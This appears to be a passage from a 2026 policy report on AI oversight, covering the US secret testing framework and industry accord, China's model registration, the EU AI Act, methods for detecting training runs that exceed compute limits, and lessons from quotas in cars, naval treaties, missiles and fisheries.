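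More than 25 organisations from the left and the right then asked the White House to publish the framework. They argued that secrecy strengthened the largest laboratories, while small developers could not prepare for a test they had not seen or know whether their next model would need one.

The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had requested the records and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). No full public version was known by early December.

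Meanwhile, the administration turned to promises from the companies. Under the accord of 29 September, each signatory agreed to four layers of control, which Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out:

- controls during training and use, to check that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways
- an internal team to check that those controls work
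- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board, to read the audits and make the company fix any problems

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to recommend how the government should oversee AI. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force's head, Jay Clayton, was considering requiring developers to report incidents.

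The government's capacity to test models shrank during the same period. The Commerce Department's testing centre had lost staff, lacked a permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. An agency this small would struggle to review several frontier models at once, and companies would have reason to doubt its independence if it reported informally to the White House.

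On 3 December the task force met the accord's signatories and announced dates for some of their promises, CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. Companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and aim to have the board committees meet by then. Each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord does not make a release conditional on the audit's result.

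### Whether this was licensing without a statute

Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating companies instead of models, concluded in June that every frontier developer now needed explicit government approval. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compares the events to those in an imaginary country with no drug regulator, where officials invite companies to a voluntary safety review. One company skips the review, a few patients go to hospital, and the government bans the drug indefinitely without saying what would get the ban lifted.

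The left-leaning Center for American Progress reaches the same conclusion. It concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but argues that together they did, because the government was deciding what standards models had to meet, who got early access and when the public could use them. It also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It is mainly concerned that one president holds this power without rules. He could secretly name one party's committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the other's, or delay a model to help a rival company in which his family had invested.

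The administration responded that the review was voluntary and that it had used export controls as a last resort against one dangerous flaw. But the government made Anthropic stop offering two models, then decided which organisations could regain access to one of them. For those two weeks, Anthropic was in the same position as a company with a suspended licence.

There is much less evidence for the months that followed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*, by mid-November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Google had two new models. Because the framework was secret, outsiders could not tell whether officials had reviewed any of these models, or what would have happened if a company had refused. The events of June and July show that the government could block a release, but they do not establish that every later model needed its consent.

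Ball does not want an FDA for AI, but he uses the drug regulator to show which protections the AI companies lacked.

| | A new drug at the FDA | AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | A statute lists the grounds for refusal | The threshold for review was classified and the framework unpublished |
| Deadline | The agency has target times for its reviews | The order capped early access at 30 days but set no date for a decision |
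| Reasons | Officials explain in writing and in detail what is wrong | Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details |
| Appeal | A company can appeal within the agency, then go to court | The order created no right to sue |

Export-control law offers companies some protection. Commerce Department regulations normally require officials to decide a licence application within 90 days or refer it to the president, and companies can appeal some decisions within the department. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including its ordinary route to judicial review. A company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers. OpenAI had fewer legal options because it had agreed to an informal request, so there was no order to challenge.

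These gaps also meant that the system gave companies little guidance on safety. If the government had stated which abilities it considered unacceptable, Anthropic could have tested Fable for them before release, and OpenAI could have tested GPT-5.6. Without criteria, companies could learn only to stay on good terms with officials. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, supports government power to block dangerous models but calls this the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and after customers had started using the product.

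The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose any restriction, courts could review it, and Congress might be able to overturn it. Ball also wants a statute, but he would leave technical questions, such as how serious a jailbreak is, to competing private bodies under public supervision. He points out that in June senior officials judged such questions in a hurry, with little technical background and strong views about the company.

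### China's registration system

China has a real approval requirement, and it applies before release. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023, a provider must pass a security assessment and register before it opens a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this includes public chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the system in four main steps:

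1. The company tests its training data and its model against a published standard.
2. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, along with its user agreement, its rules for labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials examine the documents, put their own questions to the model and send the application to the national office.
4. If the national office approves, the service appears on a public list and has to display its registration number.

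A company that builds a product on another firm's registered model can use a simpler procedure at the provincial office.

The technical standard that China published in 2024 is much more specific than anything the American government has released. A company must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. It must also ask the model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers must pass. In a separate test of refusals, the model must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions that it should refuse, and no more than 15 of 300 that it should answer. Without the limit on refusing questions it should answer, a company could pass by building a model that refused everything.

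The standard mostly covers prohibited content, including political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. It does not set a passing score for hacking ability or for the risk that a model escapes human control. A model could therefore pass every numerical test and still pose the dangers that worried American officials about Mythos.

The CAC counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, 238 of which had registered that year. The total reached 611 by 1 November 2025, and another 306 products had gone through the simpler procedure. Registrations rose from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 31 a month in 2025. China licenses these services but sets no quota on their number. The regulator does not publish how long applications take or how many it rejects, so the success rate cannot be calculated.

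Individual cases suggest that the wait can be long. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until 31 August, partly because the rules were still being written. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company's model had failed the first time for unclear reasons. The published scores evidently did not include everything applicants needed to know. The company asked competitors for advice, made adjustments and passed at the second attempt. The process took months.

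Politics can also delay an application. In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had stalled an AI service from Apple and Alibaba because of the trade dispute with the United States. The interim measures set no deadline for registering a model, although China's separate algorithm registration has a limit of 30 working days once the documents are complete.

The clearest measured difference is in which questions the models will answer. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to Chinese and American models. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. Registration gives companies a direct reason to train their models to refuse, but it cannot account for the whole gap, because Chinese models also learn from text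 that censors have already filtered.

There is little sign that registration has slowed the development of more capable models. Kimi K3 was developed under this system and released almost three years after the rules took effect. The measures exempt companies that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without applying. The standard affects training indirectly, because a company that expects to release a model has to choose acceptable data from the start, but it doesn't limit the amount of computation or the number of training runs.

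### Why the European Union's AI Act is not a licence

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer decides when the model is ready for release and does not have to wait for the Commission to reply. Under a licence that required express approval, it could not release the model until the Commission agreed.

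OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories send the Commission a report on a powerful model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time of release, but the Commission does not have to approve the report before the model is released. The Act requires advance certification by an outside body for some biometric systems, such as certain tools for identifying people. This is closer to a licence, but it covers a particular use of AI, not the training or release of a frontier model.

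The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and appoint experts to evaluate a model, with access to the source code if necessary. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about a severe risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk.

The European Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. This is the only power in the EU's AI Act that could stop a frontier model. The Act calls such a demand a "request", but a company that ignores it faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. Before making a request, the Commission can open talks with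 the developer and accept a binding promise to fix the problem instead.

European developers have most of the protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The computation threshold and the duties are public, and a company can respond to the Commission's findings before the Commission imposes a fine. The EU's courts can review the Commission's decisions and cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has no deadline for acting against a model, but the developer can sell the model in the meantime.

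The Commission can order a model withdrawn only from the European market. It could not stop a training run in California or prevent a laboratory there from using the finished model in its own research. If a model runs on the developer's servers, an order could take effect quickly because the developer can cut off European customers, but copies of an open-weight model would remain with anyone who had downloaded them. In December 2026 the enforcement powers were only four months old, and it was not yet clear how severe a risk must be before the Commission orders a withdrawal.

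## Detecting training that breaks the limit

A developer with a permit for 10²⁶ FLOP could break the limit by letting the approved run go on too long or by training another model in secret. Accurate company records would reveal the overrun. An authority could discover the secret run only after finding the chips used for it.

### Registering chips

AI chips are easiest to count where companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He proposes giving every advanced chip a unique ID and recording its owner in a registry. Auditors would then pick chips at random and check that each was where its owner claimed.

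No government was known to run such a registry by early December 2026. Manufacturers keep sales records, and export licences name the intended buyers of some chips, but a chip may have changed owners since. A registry would miss older chips that nobody declared and chips from countries that refused to take part. It also wouldn't show what a chip was computing.

Even small gaps in a chip registry would matter. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 15.7 million H100s. If a registry covered 99% of that stock, the remaining 157,000 could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second each. An evader could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in a year with a twentieth of them.

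Smuggling has probably happened on a similar scale. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China the year before. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faced allegations in 2026 that it had helped supply restricted chips to China.

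Finished models can also provide evidence, though only after the training is over. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese laboratories. The laboratories could only have rented or smuggled those chips.

A licence for large clusters would add a check on chips in use. The United States has had no general duty to report such clusters since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. An owner could avoid needing a licence by dividing the chips among sites below the threshold. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends that thresholds count memory as well as speed. Fifty of Nvidia's older A100 chips are slightly slower than 16 H100s, but they have about three times as much memory, so they can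 hold a much larger model.

### Checking cloud customers

A developer can rent chips instead of buying them, so its name may never appear in a chip registry. Under a Commerce Department rule on foreign rentals, issued on 16 November 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company access to more than a set amount of computing power. The same applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries.

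The rule measures computing power by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold is 12 million, or about 760 H100s. A customer just below the threshold would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must obtain records showing that the data centre has investigated who owns its customers, including through intermediaries. If the data centre will not answer, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. Capacity at separate data centres counts together if they share work, and chips already installed may need a new authorisation if their use changes.

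These checks could reveal a lot of computing power, because ChinaTalk estimates that about a fifth of China's AI computation runs on chips rented abroad. Among clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, the share is a third, equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule, and notes that it does not yet cover data centres inside the United States.

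The rule concerns who rents the chips, whereas a training quota would also require providers to report what customers do with them. A customer might split one run into several jobs to stay below a reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud providers could probably detect this from information they can realistically collect. But a provider can examine only its own customers' jobs, so an authority would have to combine reports to find a run spread across several providers.

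### Electricity, satellite images and inspectors

An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, so a cluster of 100,000 draws about 140 megawatts. A building drawing this much power needs a large grid connection and extensive cooling equipment. Rahman thinks frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden from people who study satellite images and the power grid, and Epoch AI already tracks these data centres.

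Electricity records could also show that an owner had understated the number of chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If an operator declared 10,000 H100s but drew 28 megawatts instead of the expected 14, officials would have a reason to visit. They could not reliably tell from total power use alone whether the chips were training a model or running one for customers.

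On-site inspectors could examine the hardware and question staff. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such visits, combined with digital records, would make an unapproved run extremely difficult to hide. That is plausible for data centres the inspectors know about, but they could not visit undiscovered ones.

Outside oversight exists in a limited form. The Commerce Department approved the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal as the security consultant for a group of advanced chips at KAUST, a Saudi university. The firm discloses this role in *Verifying The Stack* (2026), and the role gives it a commercial interest in recommending such oversight. A draft export rule went further and could have required visits by American officials to installations of up to 200,000 chips, according to The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*.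 The rule was not final when the newspaper described it in March 2026.

### Reporting functions in chips

A trusted server could help to verify a chip's location by sending it a coded question that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Someone who smuggled the chip to another continent could not fake a faster reply.

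Another proposal is to store a time-limited licence in each chip, which would stop working unless the authority renewed the licence. Belfield describes a third method, in which auditors send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. Auditors learn whether the chip is in use but nothing about what it is computing.

The March draft would have let some buyers of fewer than 1,000 chips avoid a licence if they installed software that stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it was developing optional software for customers to check where their chips were. This software will not detect buyers who don't install it. Millions of chips already in use may also lack the security features needed for stronger checks. Researchers have designed separate processors that would sit beside an AI chip and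 enforce agreed rules, but factories would need time to produce them in quantity.

### Auditing a known company's computation

An auditor at a known company can compare several records of the same run. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million chip-hours on H100s at the speed assumed earlier. If the company logged 90 million, the run probably reached 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The company might say its chips ran inefficiently, so the auditor should also calculate the FLOP from the model's size and the amount of training data, and compare the hours with the electricity bill.

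Dean and Larsen's proposed compute disclosures would cover everything the company's chips do, because capping research's share of computation requires knowing the total. For each research job, the company would log the person responsible, the type of chip, the hours, the code and the datasets. For work serving customers, it would log the account, the model, the number of tokens and whether the results went into training. Each job would link to any others it started, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the AI agent that launched it.

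Converting chip-hours into a common unit can change the result a good deal. Figures in Rahman's paper show that Nvidia's GB200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 with 16-bit numbers, while an A100 is about a third as fast. Suppose a company spends a million hours on GB200s for research and a million on A100s for customers. Research accounts for half the hours but 88% of the computation. Peak speed is an imperfect measure because memory limits some jobs more than arithmetic does. The company would therefore publish the conversion rates it used.

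After separating capabilities research from other work, the company would estimate how much of its computing capacity was idle, including spare chips and new racks not yet in service. Without that estimate, a company could report secret work as downtime. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that unclear accounting rules create loopholes, and call for standards that reduce gaming without discouraging safety work.

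Each published report would state the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classed as unrelated to capabilities. Larger projects would be more likely to enter the sample. The chance that it includes at least one misclassified project is 1 − (1 − f)³⁰, where f is the misclassified share of that computation:

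- If f is 10%, the chance is 96%.
- If f is 2%, the chance is 45%.

If a new sample were drawn every two weeks, even the smaller share would almost certainly appear in one within a few months. But readers would have to recognise the project as capabilities research from the company's own description, so an outside auditor would check the underlying records.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents that carry penalties for false statements. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then moving to financial reports or a dedicated law. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would hardly deter a company with billions at stake. Greater liability would give directors a strong reason to check the figures themselves. As of early December 2026, no company was known to publish audited disclosures of this kind.

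### How reliable the audits would be

Dean and Larsen say their basic method is "not sufficiently robust to verify an AI slowdown", because a real limit would give companies a strong incentive to cheat. They worry most about misclassified research and unlogged work on outside chips. Executives might lie, or employees might hide work from their bosses. Dean and Larsen think that with additional measures, auditors could keep the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

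A 6% error would matter more under a strict cap. If the 6% is a share of a company's total computation, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities research might actually use 21%, 40% more than it claims. Under the AI Futures Project's plan to leave 5% for capabilities, the true figure could be 11%, more than twice the limit. The 6% is also an estimate for a system that nobody has tested on a company determined to cheat.

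The AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as privileged employees. It thinks interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough. A secret training run requires engineers, and any of them might report it. SB 53 already protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, though this protection is narrower than a general right to report breaches of a training limit.

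Lifland argues that even limits that do not mention computation usually need verified disclosures. For example, a company could obey a 90-day wait on its monitored chips while running the new model on unmonitored chips to do research. Better auditing of known chips and tracking of unknown ones therefore depend on each other.

### Training spread over many sites

Developers usually put their chips in one place because the chips exchange large amounts of data during training. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes two alternatives. A large company could link several of its own data centres, or a community of smaller owners could train a model together over the internet.

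Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a 10-gigawatt training run split across about a dozen sites spanning thousands of kilometres. Officials could still find each site from its size and power use, but they would have to show that all of them were training the same model.

Training spread across small sites is harder to detect. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 over home internet connections would take about 5,000 years with ordinary methods. Newer methods reduce the data sent between sites by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes, and by compressing what they exchange. These methods waste some computing power because the copies drift apart between exchanges.

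By December 2025, projects that used these methods over the internet had used only about a thousandth as much computation as the largest models. Their computation had grown about twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can gather enough chips this decade.

A rich company trying to evade a limit could buy them. Rahman simulated such a company, which kept every site below the 16-H100 limit in the MIRI draft treaty, used ordinary internet connections and trained for up to about two years. He adjusted the first column below for the efficiency lost by spreading the work across sites. The last column gives the size of an efficient run in one data centre that would produce an equally good model.

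| Computation reached | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent efficient run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A company could break the MIRI draft's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP with two small sites and less than $2 million of hardware. At 10²⁶ FLOP, however, the model would be only as good as one from a centralised run with a fifth of the compute, because the limited memory at each site forces the company to train a fairly small model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman considers the adjustment for this inefficiency somewhat too pessimistic, since developers often choose smaller models anyway to save on running costs.

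His broad finding is better supported than his exact numbers. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and he extrapolates to up to 250 times that number. The largest published run of this type used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. He also assumes the company can find tens of trillions of tokens of good training data.

Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic would help, because the data is encrypted and its volume would not stand out. He has more confidence in chip registries, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and ordinary intelligence work. At 10²⁵ FLOP, spreading out the work costs about three times as much as training in one place, so the company would have to acquire more chips and would leave more purchase records.

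### How large a hidden run could be

A secret cluster in one building would be more efficient than hundreds of tiny ones. The table uses the same assumptions about H100s as the earlier examples:

| Chips | Power | Computation in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

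A thousand chips would fit into part of an ordinary commercial data centre and draw about as much power as a thousand American homes, so without a registry, a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP could plausibly escape notice. That is half the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, but with newer algorithms it would produce a better model. Hiding a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be much riskier, because it would require either a 14-megawatt site or thousands of small ones, though a government might manage it at a military base. A new site for a 10²⁷ FLOP run would be hard to hide from satellites.

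The easiest place to hide a large training run may be inside a company that already has plenty of chips. If a company owned the equivalent of a million H100s and auditors missed 6% of its computation, the missed computation could total about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. That is more than seven times the computation of Rahman's network of 4,706 secret sites, and the company would need no extra buildings or purchases. For limits near the frontier, an authority would probably gain more by carefully auditing the largest developers than by searching for small clusters.

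### Verification between the United States and China

Each government can already photograph the other's large data centres and estimate their power use. American officials also have records of chip exports, but smuggling makes these records incomplete. They know less about the chips that China makes itself. Neither government can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or running an old one.

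Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives examples of what the two countries might want to prove to each other: that certain chips run only finished models, that a model in use is the one that passed agreed tests, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Amodo is developing tools for proving such claims. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the American government speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other.

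It is difficult to prove how a data centre uses its chips without revealing its secrets. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that monitor the network between chips and let inspectors check randomly chosen pieces of work. Confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The equipment could in principle use parts already on sale, and no country would have to trust chips made by another. Guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had bypassed the devices, and the method would work only at declared sites.

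Simpler measures could come first. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between racks of chips with links about as fast as an internet connection. The racks could still run models for customers. But Rahman's simulations suggest that low-communication training would work at such speeds, so the change would make a forbidden run slower and less efficient but wouldn't prevent it. According to the same paper, nobody has yet demonstrated a robust way to prove that chips are doing permitted work or that their memory holds nothing else.

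Export controls complicate any shared registry of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) notes that control over chips is contested because some countries already restrict their export. China might suspect that the United States would use an inventory of Chinese chips to tighten those restrictions.

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage over computing inspectors because the material they monitor does not disappear. They weigh uranium and plutonium, and compare what entered a plant with what left and what remains. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so a shortfall of that size is cause for alarm. Inspectors also wipe surfaces to collect particles that can reveal past enrichment.

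Inspectors need reliable records made while the chips were running. A chip that performed a banned computation last month looks the same as any other, and the company can copy the resulting model elsewhere and delete the original. Chemical weapons, by contrast, leave traces. In 1992, investigators took soil from the Kurdish village of Birjinni, which Iraqi aircraft had bombed four years earlier, and a British laboratory found breakdown products of mustard gas and sarin. Atmospheric scientists can also detect illegal production of CFCs from the air.

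Inspectors could test whether a declared training run was genuine by repeating part of it. If the developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, inspectors can choose two consecutive copies, rerun the training between them and check that the result matches, apart from small rounding differences. This would not uncover an undeclared run.

To look for undeclared sites, the two countries would need the right to visit places that neither had listed. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no country used this power in the treaty's first 25 years. Even a mistaken accusation could cause a crisis. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons as a warning against acting on ambiguous technical signs. It proposes that inspectors test the system for false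 alarms beforehand, and that both sides agree on steps for disclosing more information until they can tell whether a technical fault or deliberate cheating caused an alarm.

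## How firms responded to quotas in other industries

A company could get around a limit on AI training without training in secret. In other industries, most firms technically complied with their quotas but changed something the quotas did not count. Some raced to use up a shared quota before their rivals did, and a few broke the law.

### Making each unit larger or better

In early 1981 American car makers were losing sales to Japan, and two senators proposed limiting Japanese imports to 1.6 million cars a year. On 1 May the Japanese government agreed to limit exports itself. *Voluntary Export Restraint in U.S. Autos, 1980-81* (Feenstra, 1984) gives the first-year ceiling as 1.68 million cars, or about 1.83 million with utility vehicles and exports to Puerto Rico. Japan's trade ministry gave each manufacturer a fixed share. Imports came within a thousand vehicles of the ceiling and were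 9% lower than the year before.

The ceiling applied to the number of cars and not to their value, so manufacturers had a reason to send more expensive ones. Suppose that scarcity lets them add $1,000 to the price of any car:

| | Small car | Large car | Large car's price relative to the small one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $5,000 | $10,000 | 2.00 |
| Quota | $6,000 | $11,000 | 1.83 |
| 15% tariff instead | $5,750 | $11,500 | 2.00 |

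Under the quota, the large car becomes cheaper relative to the small one, and more buyers choose it. A tariff leaves the comparison unchanged.

To test this, Feenstra collected the prices and features of 22 Japanese models. He estimated how much buyers paid for weight, horsepower, air conditioning and other features, then used the results to separate better cars from dearer ones. American small cars faced the same inflation but no quota, so he subtracted their increases:

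| Change from 1980 to 1981 | Japanese imports | American small cars | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price | 19.8% | 11.4% | 8.4 points |
| Quality | 6.0% | 0.7% | 5.3 points |

About two-thirds of the price increase that Feenstra attributed to the quota on Japanese cars paid for better cars. The Datsun 810 Maxima, for example, became heavier and gained air conditioning and an automatic gearbox as standard. Its sales rose sharply while total Japanese sales fell. Feenstra's calculation assumes that American manufacturers did not use the quota to raise their own small-car prices. If they did, the quota raised prices by more than he estimated.

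Japanese trucks provide a better comparison, because the United States limited them with a 25% tariff instead of a quota. *Quality Change Under Trade Restraints in Japanese Autos* (Feenstra 1988) found substantial upgrading in cars between 1979 and 1985 but no clear change in trucks, as the theory predicts. *Measuring the Welfare Effect of Quality Change* (Feenstra 1993) estimates that car prices rose by 49% from 1980 to 1985 and quality by about 25%. Manufacturers earned an extra $434 per car from the quota in 1981 and $1,096 in 1984. Buyers valued the added features at less than they paid for them, a waste of about $500 per car in 1985.

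Japanese companies could also build cars in the United States, where the export limit did not apply. In *The cap on cars from Japan, the rescue of Detroit*, American Compass, which campaigns for this kind of industrial policy, credits the limit with the growth of car manufacturing in the American South. But Nissan had announced its Tennessee factory in 1980, before the limit existed, so the limit cannot explain the first factories, though it probably encouraged later ones.

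A quota on the number of AI training runs would have a similar effect if developers could still choose the size of each run and larger runs earned them more.

Arms-control treaties restrained governments rather than firms, but ship and missile designers reacted in much the same way. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) that Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy could have. Britain and the United States were allowed 525,000 tons each and Japan 315,000. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons. Cruisers could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, but the treaty did not limit their number.

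All five navies then built cruisers close to the maximum size. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit the number of cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan responded by building the Mogami class, large cruisers that carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns. It declared their weight as 8,500 tons, though they were considerably heavier. After the treaties expired, it replaced the guns with 8-inch ones.

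The Washington treaty achieved its main aim for a time. Its members scrapped dozens of capital ships, finished or unfinished, and built almost no new battleships for a decade. The treaty texts and ships' records show the shift to cruisers, but historians cannot measure how much the treaty contributed to it, because there were no similar navies without a treaty to compare with the five that signed. Navies would have built some cruisers anyway to patrol long trade routes.

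AI developers could respond as the navies did if an unrestricted activity, such as post-training, were a good enough substitute for the restricted one.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I agreements. One of them froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles for five years and capped launchers in submarines, but did not limit warheads. In 1970 the United States had begun to deploy the Minuteman III missile, which could send three warheads to separate targets. By 1975 it had 550 of them, with up to 1,650 warheads in silos that had held one warhead each. The Soviet Union deployed its own missiles with multiple warheads from the mid-1970s.

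SALT I did not cause the American programme to put multiple warheads on each missile, which began before the freeze. But the freeze allowed multiple warheads, and both countries deployed them. Later negotiators corrected this by changing what the limits counted. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979, set separate limits on missiles with multiple warheads, and the START treaty of 1991 limited the warheads themselves.

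The equivalent for AI would be a quota on models or chips when developers could get much more out of each one, for example by letting a finished model reason for longer.

### Racing to use a shared quota

Before 1995, managers of the Alaskan halibut fishery capped the total catch for the year and closed the season when the fleet reached the cap. No boat had its own share. A crew that waited for good weather might find that others had already caught the fish, so every crew had a reason to buy a faster boat and go out at once.

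*The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota Program*, by Szymkowiak, Marrinan and Kasperski, describes the result for halibut. The season shrank to a few days, and managers sometimes could not close it before the fleet exceeded the limit. Crews lost gear in the crowded waters and paid less attention to safety. The whole year's catch reached the processing plants at about the same time, so most of it had to be frozen and sold for less. The season for sablefish, another Alaskan species, also shrank, from nearly a year to a few weeks in some areas, as boats joined the fishery. The sablefish fishery had ten times as many boats over 50 feet long in 1988 as in 1982.

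In 1995 the managers divided both catches into individual quotas, which they gave to fishermen based on their past catches. Quota holders could now fish at any time in a season of more than eight months without losing fish to faster boats.

Other things changed in the halibut fishery over the same years, so its history alone does not prove that individual quotas ended the race. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith (2017) provided a much stronger test in *Catch shares slow the race to fish*. They matched each of 39 American fisheries that had adopted individual or group quotas with a similar fishery that had not done so at the time, and compared how the timing of the catch changed in each pair.

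*New evidence that catch shares slow the “race to fish”* reports that crews with their own quotas took, on average, about one month longer to land 80% of the catch. But the season became shorter in a few fisheries, mostly those for cheaper fish in places where crews caught several species. Birkenbach and two colleagues suggest that crews caught the cheap fish quickly to leave more time for the valuable ones.

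Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith warn in *Slowing the race to fish* that a limit on the industry's total catch can make racing worse if nobody has a secure share. The same would happen in AI if all developers shared one annual national limit of, say, 10²⁷ FLOP, because each would want to start its largest run on 1 January and might cut short its safety tests to do so.

Between the start of Alaska's individual quota programme and 2014, the number of halibut boats fell by 73% and the number of halibut quota holders fell by 44%. For sablefish, the figures were 67% and 21%. Having fewer boats lowered costs, and many of the boats that left moved to other fisheries. But young fishermen now had to buy an expensive quota share before they could start, much as New York's cab drivers had to buy a medallion.

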